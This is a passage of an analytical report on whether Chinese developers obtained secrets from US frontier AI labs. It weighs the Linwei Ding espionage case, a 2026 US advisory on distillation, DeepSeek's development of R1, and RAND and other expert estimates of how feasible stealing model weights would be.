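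Outside threats are another possible explanation. US authorities warned technology startups in 2024 that China and other adversaries were trying harder to obtain their data, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. That same year, a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malware to OpenAI's staff, Fortune (2024) reports. The malware could have taken screenshots and copied data out. OpenAI said that its existing controls stopped the attack. This is weak evidence against the idea that novices could have broken in easily, since phishing is among the most common attacks and any large company should be able to block some of it.

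The best-supported cause of the later acceleration is the Chinese developer DeepSeek's release of a rival reasoning model in January 2025. A person close to OpenAI's security team told the Financial Times that the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". The release cannot explain why OpenAI introduced the tents, because it was already using them for o1 in 2024. Several of the other measures also don't address distillation, which is what OpenAI accused DeepSeek of. A company can distil a model by asking it questions over the internet, without entering a building or touching a research computer, so fingerprint scanners would not prevent it. OpenAI did add defences against distillation, but the locks and offline systems make more sense if DeepSeek convinced OpenAI's leaders that Chinese competitors were close behind and that OpenAI's remaining secrets were worth more than they had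 thought.

Some of OpenAI's motives for tightening security may have had nothing to do with China. City AM mentions rumours of internal leaks, and Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, discusses the clampdown alongside the competition with Meta for researchers. Tents protect secrets from journalists and Californian competitors just as well as from the Ministry of State Security. OpenAI said it was investing heavily in security as it sought to lead the industry. That explanation can't be ruled out, and the measures would look the same from outside whatever the motive.

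The essay may have added to the pressure, but the only evidence for this is the timing, which also fits several other explanations. Dated records of who approved the first tents, and why, could settle the question. Whatever its reasons, OpenAI did tighten its security, and that matters for judging the forecast that secrets would leak unless the labs improved.

The reason for later changes is clearer. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to strengthen its security further after a July 2026 incident in its research environment.

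### What the controls cost

A person familiar with OpenAI's tents told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." According to McKay, some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with, and the company has since refined them. Under such restrictions, a researcher outside the tent may repeat an experiment that failed inside it, without either side being allowed to find out.

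EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) says that, according to Reuters' sources, added controls take up engineers' time, slow the work and could complicate OpenAI's plans for a stock-market listing. Fairly open research also helps the labs to recruit and encourages creative work. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that labs stay exposed, even to the country's greatest adversaries, because AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. Aschenbrenner said much the same about his own time at OpenAI.

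None of these people estimated the length of the delay, so outsiders cannot tell whether the controls caused a few awkward conversations at OpenAI or delayed each model by several weeks.

### Vetting and foreign-born researchers

Cryptopolitan reports that several insiders and observers feared OpenAI's stricter vetting policies might alienate employees of Asian descent, or lead to scrutiny based on nationality instead of actual signs of a threat. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI's HR department had made a much blunter version of this objection to him after his memo. There are no public figures on how many Chinese-born researchers the labs have turned away or investigated since they tightened their checks.

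American labs depend heavily on foreign researchers, so how labs vet them affects research as well as fairness. Dwoskin and colleagues reported that Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, called in April 2026 for a faster path to citizenship for such workers and described them as a "national strategic asset". In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue that labs can keep recruiting the world's best researchers if they vet people according to risk and do not exclude whole groups.

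Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers born in China, two of whom pass secrets to Chinese intelligence. A check that catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would flag, on average, 1.6 spies and about 50 innocent people. Only about 3 percent of the people flagged would be spies. The numbers are invented, but any check for something so rare will mostly flag innocent people. A flag can therefore justify a closer look at what someone has been downloading, but not a dismissal.

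A rule based on Chinese birth would also have missed the engineer in the bugging case, who is a Saudi national. And it could help rivals recruit. A researcher who leaves an American lab because colleagues treat them as a suspect takes their knowledge along, and a Chinese company would be glad to hire them.

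## What Chinese developers are known to have obtained

Aschenbrenner forecast that key breakthroughs would leak to China by June 2026, a date that has now passed. To confirm his forecast, investigators would have to trace an important unpublished method from an American lab to China, whether it got there through espionage, gossip or poaching staff.

*Situational Awareness* contains a prediction that outsiders can check. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead of China by default, and wrote that Chinese labs without the new American methods would be "stuck at the data wall". If Chinese labs got past the wall through their own work, keeping the methods secret would have protected much less than he hoped.

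Outsiders can rarely tell where a Chinese developer got a method. American labs keep their own methods secret, so nobody else can check the Chinese ones against them for signs of copying. A lab may also take a long time to notice a theft, as Google did in the best-documented case.

### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, the Google employee whose arrest Aschenbrenner cited in 2024, was a software engineer who joined the company in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI supercomputers. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took details of Google's custom AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a network card used in the supercomputers. These secrets would help a company build the computers that train AI models, but they did not include a model's weights or a new training method.

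The Justice Department's press release mentions more than 2,000 stolen pages, but prosecutors later cited 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how Google discovered the theft. Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google confronted him only in December 2023, after he had uploaded more files during a trip to China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had pitched his own AI startup to investors in Beijing. It then searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. While Ding was in China,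 a colleague had been scanning his badge at the office to make him appear to be at work.

Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Prosecutors said that Google gave access to the trade secrets only to staff whose jobs involved them. Either way, one engineer used a notes app to get the documents out of Google, which Aschenbrenner thought probably had the best security.

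In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in August but threw out the espionage ones, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Courthouse News reported his earlier ruling that economic espionage does not require a foreign government to sponsor the theft. Prosecutors needed to prove only that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of that.

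Chhabria said the trial produced no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He thought the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government". Ding had finished the main uploads by then. Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The acquittal removes the only conviction that tied a theft of AI secrets to the Chinese state, though it does not prove that the state had no interest in the files.

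Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to a day less than a year in prison, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The Ding case shows that an insider could take valuable technical secrets from Google in 2022 and 2023. It does not support Aschenbrenner's forecast, because Ding took infrastructure designs and did so before Aschenbrenner made the forecast. Ding's lawyer also told the jury that Ding never used the files or passed them on.

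In 2024, a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter sent phishing emails to OpenAI staff, which OpenAI said it had blocked. This is the closest public case of an attempt on a lab's staff.

### The 2026 advisory on distillation

American officials have accused Chinese companies of distillation much more often than of stealing files. The most detailed accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies say that six companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

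| Company | Period | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Used GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models to train V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve coding and customer-service skills |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Used Claude and Gemini models to improve M2 |
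| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Used Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 |

American labs restrict access from China, so the companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide the customer's identity. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When a lab blocked one route, their software switched to another.

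Billions of tokens is a small fraction of the data used to train a large model, but developers use far less data in the later stages of training, when the model learns to reason and follow instructions. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 10 billion tokens of American answers would have added less than 0.1 percent. For one later stage of R1's training, DeepSeek described using about 800,000 examples, which would total 4 billion tokens if each ran to 5,000. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work. That is plausible for the later stages, but the companies still had to build the underlying models themselves.

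The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", meaning that officials probably knew about it. This is a much weaker claim than that officials ordered it, and it would be true even if the government had only read about distillation in the news. The White House had made a similar accusation in April 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

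Beijing rejected the advisory within a day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's progress in AI came from technological self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story ABC News published as *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest official reply in *商务部新闻发言人就美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告答记者问* (2026). The ministry said the accusation had no basis in fact or law, called distillation a common and neutral technique, and claimed that American companies had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models in their own research reports. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to hold back Chinese companies.

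Stan (2026) points out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry did not address the allegations about particular companies. The Commerce Ministry's longer statement does not answer them either. That ministry had responded similarly in July to American accusations about Kimi K3. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Such general replies leave the factual claims largely unanswered, although a government might well give them even if the details of the allegations were wrong.

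Distillation is also a different failure from the one Aschenbrenner warned about, because a distiller works through customer access and gets neither the weights nor the code and data that produced them. A lab that protected its weights at SL5 could still have its model distilled if it sold access to it. The agencies therefore advise labs to look for accounts with unusual patterns of use, subtly change the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share information with other providers.

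The distinction is slightly less clear for chains of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Labs often hide these from customers, and the agencies say Chinese companies have tried to extract them. A full chain of thought is valuable training material, but it doesn't show how the lab taught the model to reason.

### How DeepSeek arrived at R1

Reasoning models are the best test of how a breakthrough reaches China. OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024 and said it had trained the model to reason through reinforcement learning, but did not publish the details. Reinforcement learning was one of the methods Aschenbrenner most wanted the labs to protect. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after the preview, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many tests, and published its weights and a paper on its method.

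DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a fairly simple training method. A model tries the same maths or coding problem several times, and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the reasoning in the better attempts more likely and the reasoning in the worse ones less likely. The score for each attempt is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek first applied this training to its base model without any worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

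There is good evidence that DeepSeek developed the core of this method independently. A team that included DeepSeek researchers published the scoring rule in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al.) in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI previewed o1. Within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a much smaller model, which suggests that the method did not depend on American secrets. Mark Chen, a senior research leader at OpenAI, wrote on X that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Chen was judging from DeepSeek's paper, not from inside knowledge of the company, but he knew how OpenAI had trained o1, and OpenAI had no commercial reason to credit a rival.

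Public hints also helped, though nobody can say how much. OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), showed that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, and included several complete examples of its reasoning. A competitor that knows an approach works can commit people and chips to it with much less risk. Aschenbrenner had already named reinforcement learning, self-play and synthetic data as the likely route past the data wall three months earlier.

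Distillation probably contributed some training data. Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's customer interface in 2024, according to the law and national security forum Just Security. After DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation from OpenAI's models. When Nature published the R1 research in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but said it had not added such material on purpose.

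The agencies' advisory gives less support to the idea that R1 is a copy of o1. It does not list o1 among the models DeepSeek distilled. Most of the models it does list, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after January 2025, too late to contribute to the original R1, though DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 later that year. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time. The agencies say DeepSeek extracted skills including legal work, creative writing and question answering, which are not what made R1 remarkable. OpenAI also showed o1's customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, so a distiller could not simply collect the full chains of thought.

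There is little evidence that DeepSeek learned the o1 method by hiring someone who knew it. Nobody has publicly identified a researcher who took the method from OpenAI to DeepSeek. In a Hoover Institution study of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers, Zegart and Johnston (2025) found that more than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, but that does not show that any of them worked on o1.

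There is no public evidence of espionage behind R1, such as an indictment, a forensic report or an official statement. The timing also counts slightly against deep access to OpenAI. A spy with regular access could have passed on the method while OpenAI was still developing o1, but DeepSeek did not show a reasoning model until November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI. DeepSeek then published its method, which would be an odd use for a stolen advantage. Neither point rules out a small leak. An insider could have told a friend in one sentence that reinforcement learning on checkable problems kept working at larger scale, and investigators would be unlikely to find any trace of it.

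DeepSeek most likely worked out the core method itself, took encouragement from OpenAI's preview of o1, and trained partly on answers from American models. If so, better security at OpenAI would have delayed R1 very little. OpenAI might have gained more time by not showing o1 to anyone, but it has to show customers what its models can do in order to sell them.

### How far Chinese models are behind

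Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single index. On that index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch AI also found in a separate comparison that since January 2026 the best models that anyone can download have been about four months behind the best closed ones. This is only a rough guide to China's lag, because some downloadable models are American and some Chinese models are closed. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) also put China a few months behind.

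Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls the gap between the United States and China "effectively closed" and reports that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today (2026). In March 2026 Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent. Stanford and Epoch AI disagree partly because they measure different things. Stanford compares scores on one date, while Epoch AI measures how long China takes to reach the same score, and a lead of a few percent can still take months to close.

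The pseudonymous writer scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that even the gap in time depends on the method. Labs release models every few weeks or months, and two models rarely have the same score. If a Chinese model appears in July and scores between an American model from January and another from May, the gap is six months measured from the January model and two months measured from the May one. Drawing a smooth trend through each country's results avoids this choice, and scaling01 prefers that method.

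A reasonable estimate for 2026 is that Chinese models trail American ones by about four to seven months. The true gap could be larger because American labs may hold back stronger models and a distilled model may do better on familiar tests than on new kinds of work. Axios reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said distillation lets foreign companies release models that only appear to match American ones.

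### What different amounts of theft would predict

Aschenbrenner thought poorly protected secrets were China's most likely way to stay competitive, so by his reasoning such a small gap would itself suggest a leak. But the gap has several possible causes, and the scale of distillation is a second clue.

| Extent of theft | Expected gap | Expected reliance on distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Full penetration, as in Andreessen's "nightly downloads" | Almost none if China can use stolen weights; several months or more if it has only the methods and fewer chips | Low |
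| Partial leakage of methods | Several months | High |
| No significant theft | Several months to several years, depending on what labs publish and how good Chinese researchers are | High |

Chinese developers' heavy reliance on distillation is hard to explain if China has fully penetrated the frontier labs. A company that had the weights of Claude or GPT-5 could generate as many answers as its chips allowed, including the hidden reasoning. It would have no reason to buy subscriptions through resellers and keep changing accounts. If the agencies are right about the six companies, those companies almost certainly did not have the weights of the models they were distilling.

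This argument is weaker for the Chinese state than for the companies. An intelligence service might keep stolen weights to itself, because a company that used them could reveal the source. The argument is also weaker for methods than for weights, because a developer with a stolen training recipe would still need good data, and answers from American models are a cheap way to get it.

The gap alone cannot rule out a complete theft of American methods, because using those methods takes computing power, and American export controls have limited China's access to advanced chips. Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods and larger computers each contribute about half an order of magnitude of progress a year, or a factor of ten combined. At that rate, a Chinese developer that stole every American method on the day of its discovery but had only a third of the computing power would be nearly six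 months behind, because a factor of three is 0.48 orders of magnitude. With a tenth of the computing power, it would be a year behind.

The same arithmetic fits a developer that steals nothing. A seven-month gap corresponds to about 0.58 orders of magnitude. A Chinese developer with as much computing power as its American rival would be that far behind if its methods were 14 months out of date. Real developers fall between these cases, and they can also shorten the gap through distillation. To estimate how much theft contributes, an investigator would first need to know how many chips each Chinese company actually uses and how efficiently.

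Distillation also involves a delay, because a developer cannot collect answers from an American model until the lab makes it available, and then needs time to train its own. Widespread distillation would produce Chinese models that follow American ones by several months, with or without stolen methods. The evidence therefore counts against penetration so complete that Chinese companies get usable weights, but it hardly helps distinguish partial leakage from no significant theft.

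### Whether the forecast came true

Aschenbrenner's stronger forecast, that the labs "will" leak key breakthroughs, remains unconfirmed. Six months after the forecast period ended, nobody has publicly traced an important unpublished method from an American lab to China. Some useful know-how probably reached China through conversations and job changes, since insiders describe so much loose talk, but that falls short of a key breakthrough. His milder forecast, that leaks "may well" happen without better security, is also hard to test, because OpenAI and other labs tightened their security during the same period.

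The prediction that China would be stuck without American secrets has held up poorly. DeepSeek got past the data wall with a method it had partly published before o1 appeared, and Chinese models have since stayed within months of the American frontier. But R1 is only one case, and the methods labs have developed since then may be harder to rediscover. Chinese companies seek out answers from American models, which suggests that American labs still have something they lack, though it may be computing power or good data as much as secret methods.

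New evidence could still prove Aschenbrenner right. Ding first uploaded files in May 2022, and the public learned of the case 22 months later, when prosecutors charged him. With the same delay, the public would not learn of a June 2026 theft until April 2028.

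## Estimates and inferences about what Chinese intelligence could steal

Nobody has publicly traced a stolen breakthrough from an American lab to China, so the claim that Chinese intelligence could take whatever it wants depends on inference. *Situational Awareness* makes the inference in four steps:

1. States have broken into extremely well-guarded places.
2. The labs have weaker defences than those places had.
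3. China will want the labs' secrets, and will eventually want them more than anything else.
4. China will therefore get them.

The other steps don't fully support the last one, because a state that wants a secret and has beaten stronger defences elsewhere may still fail, get caught or decide that the operation isn't worth it.

### The list of hacking feats

Aschenbrenner lists fourteen feats by "nation-states (or less advanced actors)", so he doesn't claim that states carried out all of them. He describes each in only a line, but most match well-known cases. The table sorts eight of the fourteen.

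| Feat in the essay | Matching case | Kind | Whether the description holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking any iPhone with just a phone number | Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments | State operations with a bought tool | Broadly, until Apple fixes each flaw |
| Infiltrating an air-gapped atomic weapons programme | The Stuxnet malware at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, which most experts attribute to the US and Israel | State operation | Broadly, but the aim was sabotage |
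| Modifying Google's source code | A 2009 attack on Google from China | State operation | Overstated |
| Gaining direct access to systems such as nuclear power plants | A Russian operation in 2017 against the company that runs the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas | State operation | Overstated |
| Taking 22 million security-clearance files | The theft from the US Office of Personnel Management, which US officials blamed on China | State operation | Yes |
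| Slipping malicious code into software updates | Russia's 2020 attack through the software company SolarWinds | State operation | Yes |
| Exposing 110 million customers' financial information through heating and cooling systems | The 2013 theft from the retailer Target | Crime | Partly wrong |
| Working out a password or a player's position in a video game from a computer's noise | University experiments | Laboratory demonstration | Yes, under test conditions |

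The crime belongs on the list because a state can presumably do what criminals can. The laboratory demonstration is weaker support because researchers choose the computer and the room, while a spy has to get a microphone close to the right machine at the right moment. RAND found that its experts disagreed sharply about how practical such attacks are.

Three of RAND's descriptions overstate what the attackers did. For the attack on Google, RAND cites a 2010 Wired headline saying that the hackers "had ability to alter" source code, not that they altered it. The thieves at Target logged in with a password stolen from a heating contractor and did not plant anything in a heating system. They took about 40 million card numbers, and much of the other data they took was names and contact details. At Wolf Creek, the Russian hackers got into the company's business network, which had no direct connection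 to the equipment that runs the plant.

Aschenbrenner also writes that states find dozens of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker) a year, and that these take seven years on average to detect. The seven-year figure matches a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, which found an average life of 6.9 years in a set of about 200 zero-day exploits. The set came from a single research group, so the average may differ for exploits that China holds.

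Only two of Aschenbrenner's eight cases are Chinese. The list combines the best work of several countries' agencies, and China may not be able to repeat all of it. But China's own record is formidable, and Harris and Harris add that its state hackers obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft that gave them access to customers' data in its cloud, and infiltrated major American broadband providers. The Microsoft case is more relevant to the labs than most of Aschenbrenner's examples, because labs also keep much of their work in other companies' clouds.

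China also has very many hackers. RAND cites testimony in which the FBI's director implied that there were more than 175,000. Having that many helps China attack many targets at once, but it is much weaker evidence that China can break into the hardest ones.

### From some targets to a particular lab

A list of successes cannot give a success rate, because it leaves out the failures and the successes that stayed secret. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many organisations of a lab's size and quality China has attacked without getting in.

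The labs were less isolated than some past victims but may have been better defended than others. The Office of Personnel Management had poor security, which its own inspectors had warned about for years, so a lab with mediocre defences could have been harder to steal from. Natanz was much better isolated than any lab was in 2024. But Stuxnet's makers had to get a small program into the plant, while a thief who wants a model's weights has to get terabytes out, so Natanz is a better precedent for sabotaging a model than for stealing one. This difference hardly matters for algorithmic secrets, which are much smaller than weights.

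How long an attacker must stay hidden also depends on what it wants to steal. Google, the personnel office and Microsoft's customers all found their intruders eventually. Late discovery doesn't help a lab that has lost a training method, because the thief has already learned it. But a lab that discovers an intruder halfway through copying its weights can still stop the copying.

An attack costs a state less than people often estimate. RAND points out that they often price it as if the attacker were starting from scratch, for example by counting $500,000 for a usable flaw in the Chrome browser. A state agency has usually paid for such tools already and can reuse them. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) reports that AI helps state-backed hackers work faster and on a larger scale, so the cost has probably fallen further since 2024.

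RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* estimates that a leading cyber power can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, each costing up to $10 million, but only a handful of top-priority ones. China could therefore have run a standard operation against every frontier lab in 2024 without giving up much else. A top-priority operation against a lab would have competed with operations against targets such as American weapons programmes, and Aschenbrenner himself thought China did not yet take AGI seriously enough to give a lab that priority.

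There is good evidence that Chinese companies want what the labs have. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes their distillation campaigns. But the fact that companies want better training data does not prove that an intelligence service has made the labs a priority.

Together, these points make it likely that a routine Chinese operation could have obtained some algorithmic secrets from a lab with SL1 or SL2 security. The case that it could have copied the weights unnoticed is weaker.

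### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND made the most systematic attempt to estimate what different attackers can do. It interviewed 32 experts:

- eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies
- six other senior staff at those companies
- six government specialists in information security
- six prominent security experts from industry
- four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs
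- two experts on insider threats.

The researchers first listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights. They included an attack if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for secret cases.

The experts then judged how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed at each attack. RAND showed them the provisional scores, collected objections and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. It overruled an expert who called an attack impossible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out. The final scores run from 1 to 5, and each stands for a range of 20 percentage points. The table gives some of them as percentages.

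| Attack | Lone professional | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees (social engineering) | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 20–40% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing or recruiting an insider | Up to 20% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting a spy hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Reaching an air-gapped network | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
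| Reading signals that leak from hardware | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

Standard state operations have a better than 80 percent chance with 9 of the 38 attacks, and top-priority operations with 20.

These percentages are the chances of completing one step of a theft against a weakly defended company, so they support Aschenbrenner less strongly than they appear to. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company at SL1, and it counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief never reached them.

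RAND's estimates can't easily be turned into a probability of theft, because that depends on how many routes an attacker has into a particular lab and how many steps each one takes, which RAND did not try to estimate. If a theft takes five steps in a row, each with an 80 percent chance of success, the whole route works about 33 percent of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup>). An attacker with three independent routes of this kind would succeed with at least one of them about 70 percent of the time.

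RAND used the scores to decide what each security level should require. It placed the defence against each attack in the lowest level whose attacker had more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding with that attack. For example, a standard state operation has a fair chance of reading signals that leak from hardware, while a criminal gang does not, so protection against the simplest such attacks first appears at SL4. The researchers then adjusted the lists of requirements over several rounds of consultation.

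RAND based its scores on expert opinion and checked them against real cases. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, so some scores may reflect just a few opinions. RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of the experts' views, not a mathematical average. The experts agreed much less about state attackers than about criminals and amateurs, so the scores are least reliable for attackers like China. RAND thinks the scores are more likely to underestimate states than overestimate them, because states probably have methods that outside experts have never seen.

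### Other expert estimates

| Who made the judgement | People consulted | What they judged | How likely theft or penetration was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed expert in *Situational Awareness* (2024) | 1 | Whether China could take the weights of an AGI if that were its first priority | "Likely" after a private crash programme; under 10% only with something like a government project |
| RAND (2024) | 32 | Single steps of an attack on an average technology company | A range for each step, none for a whole theft |
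| Harris and Harris (2025) | More than 100 | Whether China has penetrated the frontier labs | "Almost certainly" |
| Thiergart, in *Security* (2025) | Her own estimate | Which security level most labs had reached | No probability |

Only the unnamed expert in the table gives even a rough number for the likelihood of weight theft. The estimate is for a future AGI, after the labs have rushed to improve their security, and with China trying as hard as it can. It is therefore not direct evidence of how easily China could have stolen weights from a lab in 2024. The expert also gives no time period, although China would be much more likely to succeed given ten years than six months.

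Harris and Harris make a much stronger claim about the present, writing that all the frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". American intelligence analysts use "almost certainly" for a probability of at least 95 percent, though the two consultants may mean it more loosely. Their 100 interviews weren't a poll on this question, and many interviewees specialised in other subjects, such as energy, data-centre construction and constitutional law.

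Much also depends on what "penetrated" means. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the labs have 5,000 employees and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting to Chinese intelligence. The chance of at least one informant is over 99 percent. But if only 50 people know the details of a particular breakthrough, the chance that at least one of them is an informant is about 5 percent. Penetration could therefore be nearly certain while most key secrets stayed safe. This protection depends on compartmentalisation. If all 5,000 employees can read everything, as Aschenbrenner more or less alleged, a single informant can pass on any secret.

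National security professionals also described to Harris and Harris how China might use its access. It would watch an American lab approach superintelligence, copy what it needed, quietly sabotage the lab's further work and give the stolen technology to Chinese companies to finish. The professionals considered this scenario "a very real possibility" but did not say it had happened.

Thiergart placed most labs between SL2 and SL3 in May 2025, and added in *Security* that they were not protected against a state that made them a priority target. Her SL5 Task Force has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, national security leaders and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The participants are working together on a security standard and have not necessarily endorsed Thiergart's estimate.

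*After Mythos*, a 2026 policy paper from the think tank IAPS, judges that the security of most frontier companies leaves them vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. A lab that capable criminals can steal from is below SL3. This is slightly more pessimistic than Thiergart's estimate of a year earlier, but the two are compatible if most labs had still not finished moving to SL3.

These experts broadly agree that a determined state could beat the labs' defences, but several of them may have drawn on the same sources. Thiergart uses RAND's scale, and RAND interviewed lab staff and former intelligence or security officials, as did Harris and Harris. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. None of them asked a panel how likely China was to steal a particular lab's weights by a particular date.

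### From business systems to weights

Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, posted on 6 December, points out that security startups broke into frontier labs that year "in a matter of hours". He infers that a state could easily steal the labs' secrets, including a future AI system that does research better than any human. He argues that America should not let its labs push the frontier until that changes.

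This is partly right, because what a small firm reached is a minimum for what a state could reach by the same route. Hacktron and Cathedral stopped early because they were only testing the labs' security. A state has more people and more time, and would have kept going.

The argument is strong for business systems, because the testers entered those. It is also fairly strong for algorithmic secrets, since Hacktron reached a code repository that reportedly contains some of OpenAI's. It is weaker for weights, because a thief would also have to get from the business systems to the ones that hold the weights, and then copy a huge file without anyone stopping the transfer.

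Some invented numbers illustrate how much the steps after the initial break-in matter. Suppose a state has a 95 percent chance of entering a lab's business systems. If the lab separates its systems poorly, the state might then have an 80 percent chance of reaching the weights and the same chance of copying them, or about 61 percent overall. At a lab with good separation, those chances might be 10 and 30 percent, or about 2.9 percent overall. Proof that the state can always enter the business systems would raise that last figure only to 3 percent. The startups' tests were about this first step, while the difference between the two labs is in the later steps.

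Business systems can still be a path to weights. An intruder might find that a login for a business system also works on the systems that hold the weights. Hacktron found this kind of overlap between OpenAI's public forum and its employees' accounts. An intruder who can change a lab's code might also wait for the altered code to run on the machines that hold the weights. Both routes require some connection between the lab's ordinary systems and its weights, but a large company can easily leave one by accident.

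The simplest such accident is a forgotten copy. RAND warns that a thief can take the weights from a less secure copy even if the lab's other defences are excellent, and it urges labs to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. RAND also knew of at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Meta's leak involved a copy it had given to selected researchers, and the leak from the French developer Mistral involved a copy it had given to a customer, whose employee passed it on. Neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's main systems.

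Nobody outside the labs knows how well they separate their model weights from everything else. The 2026 break-ins don't show this, because the intruders may never have tried to reach the weights. Harjas's argument is therefore strong for the secrets that labs had in 2026, but it remains unproven for the theft he fears most, which is of the weights of an AI that can do AI research.

### What the secrets would be worth

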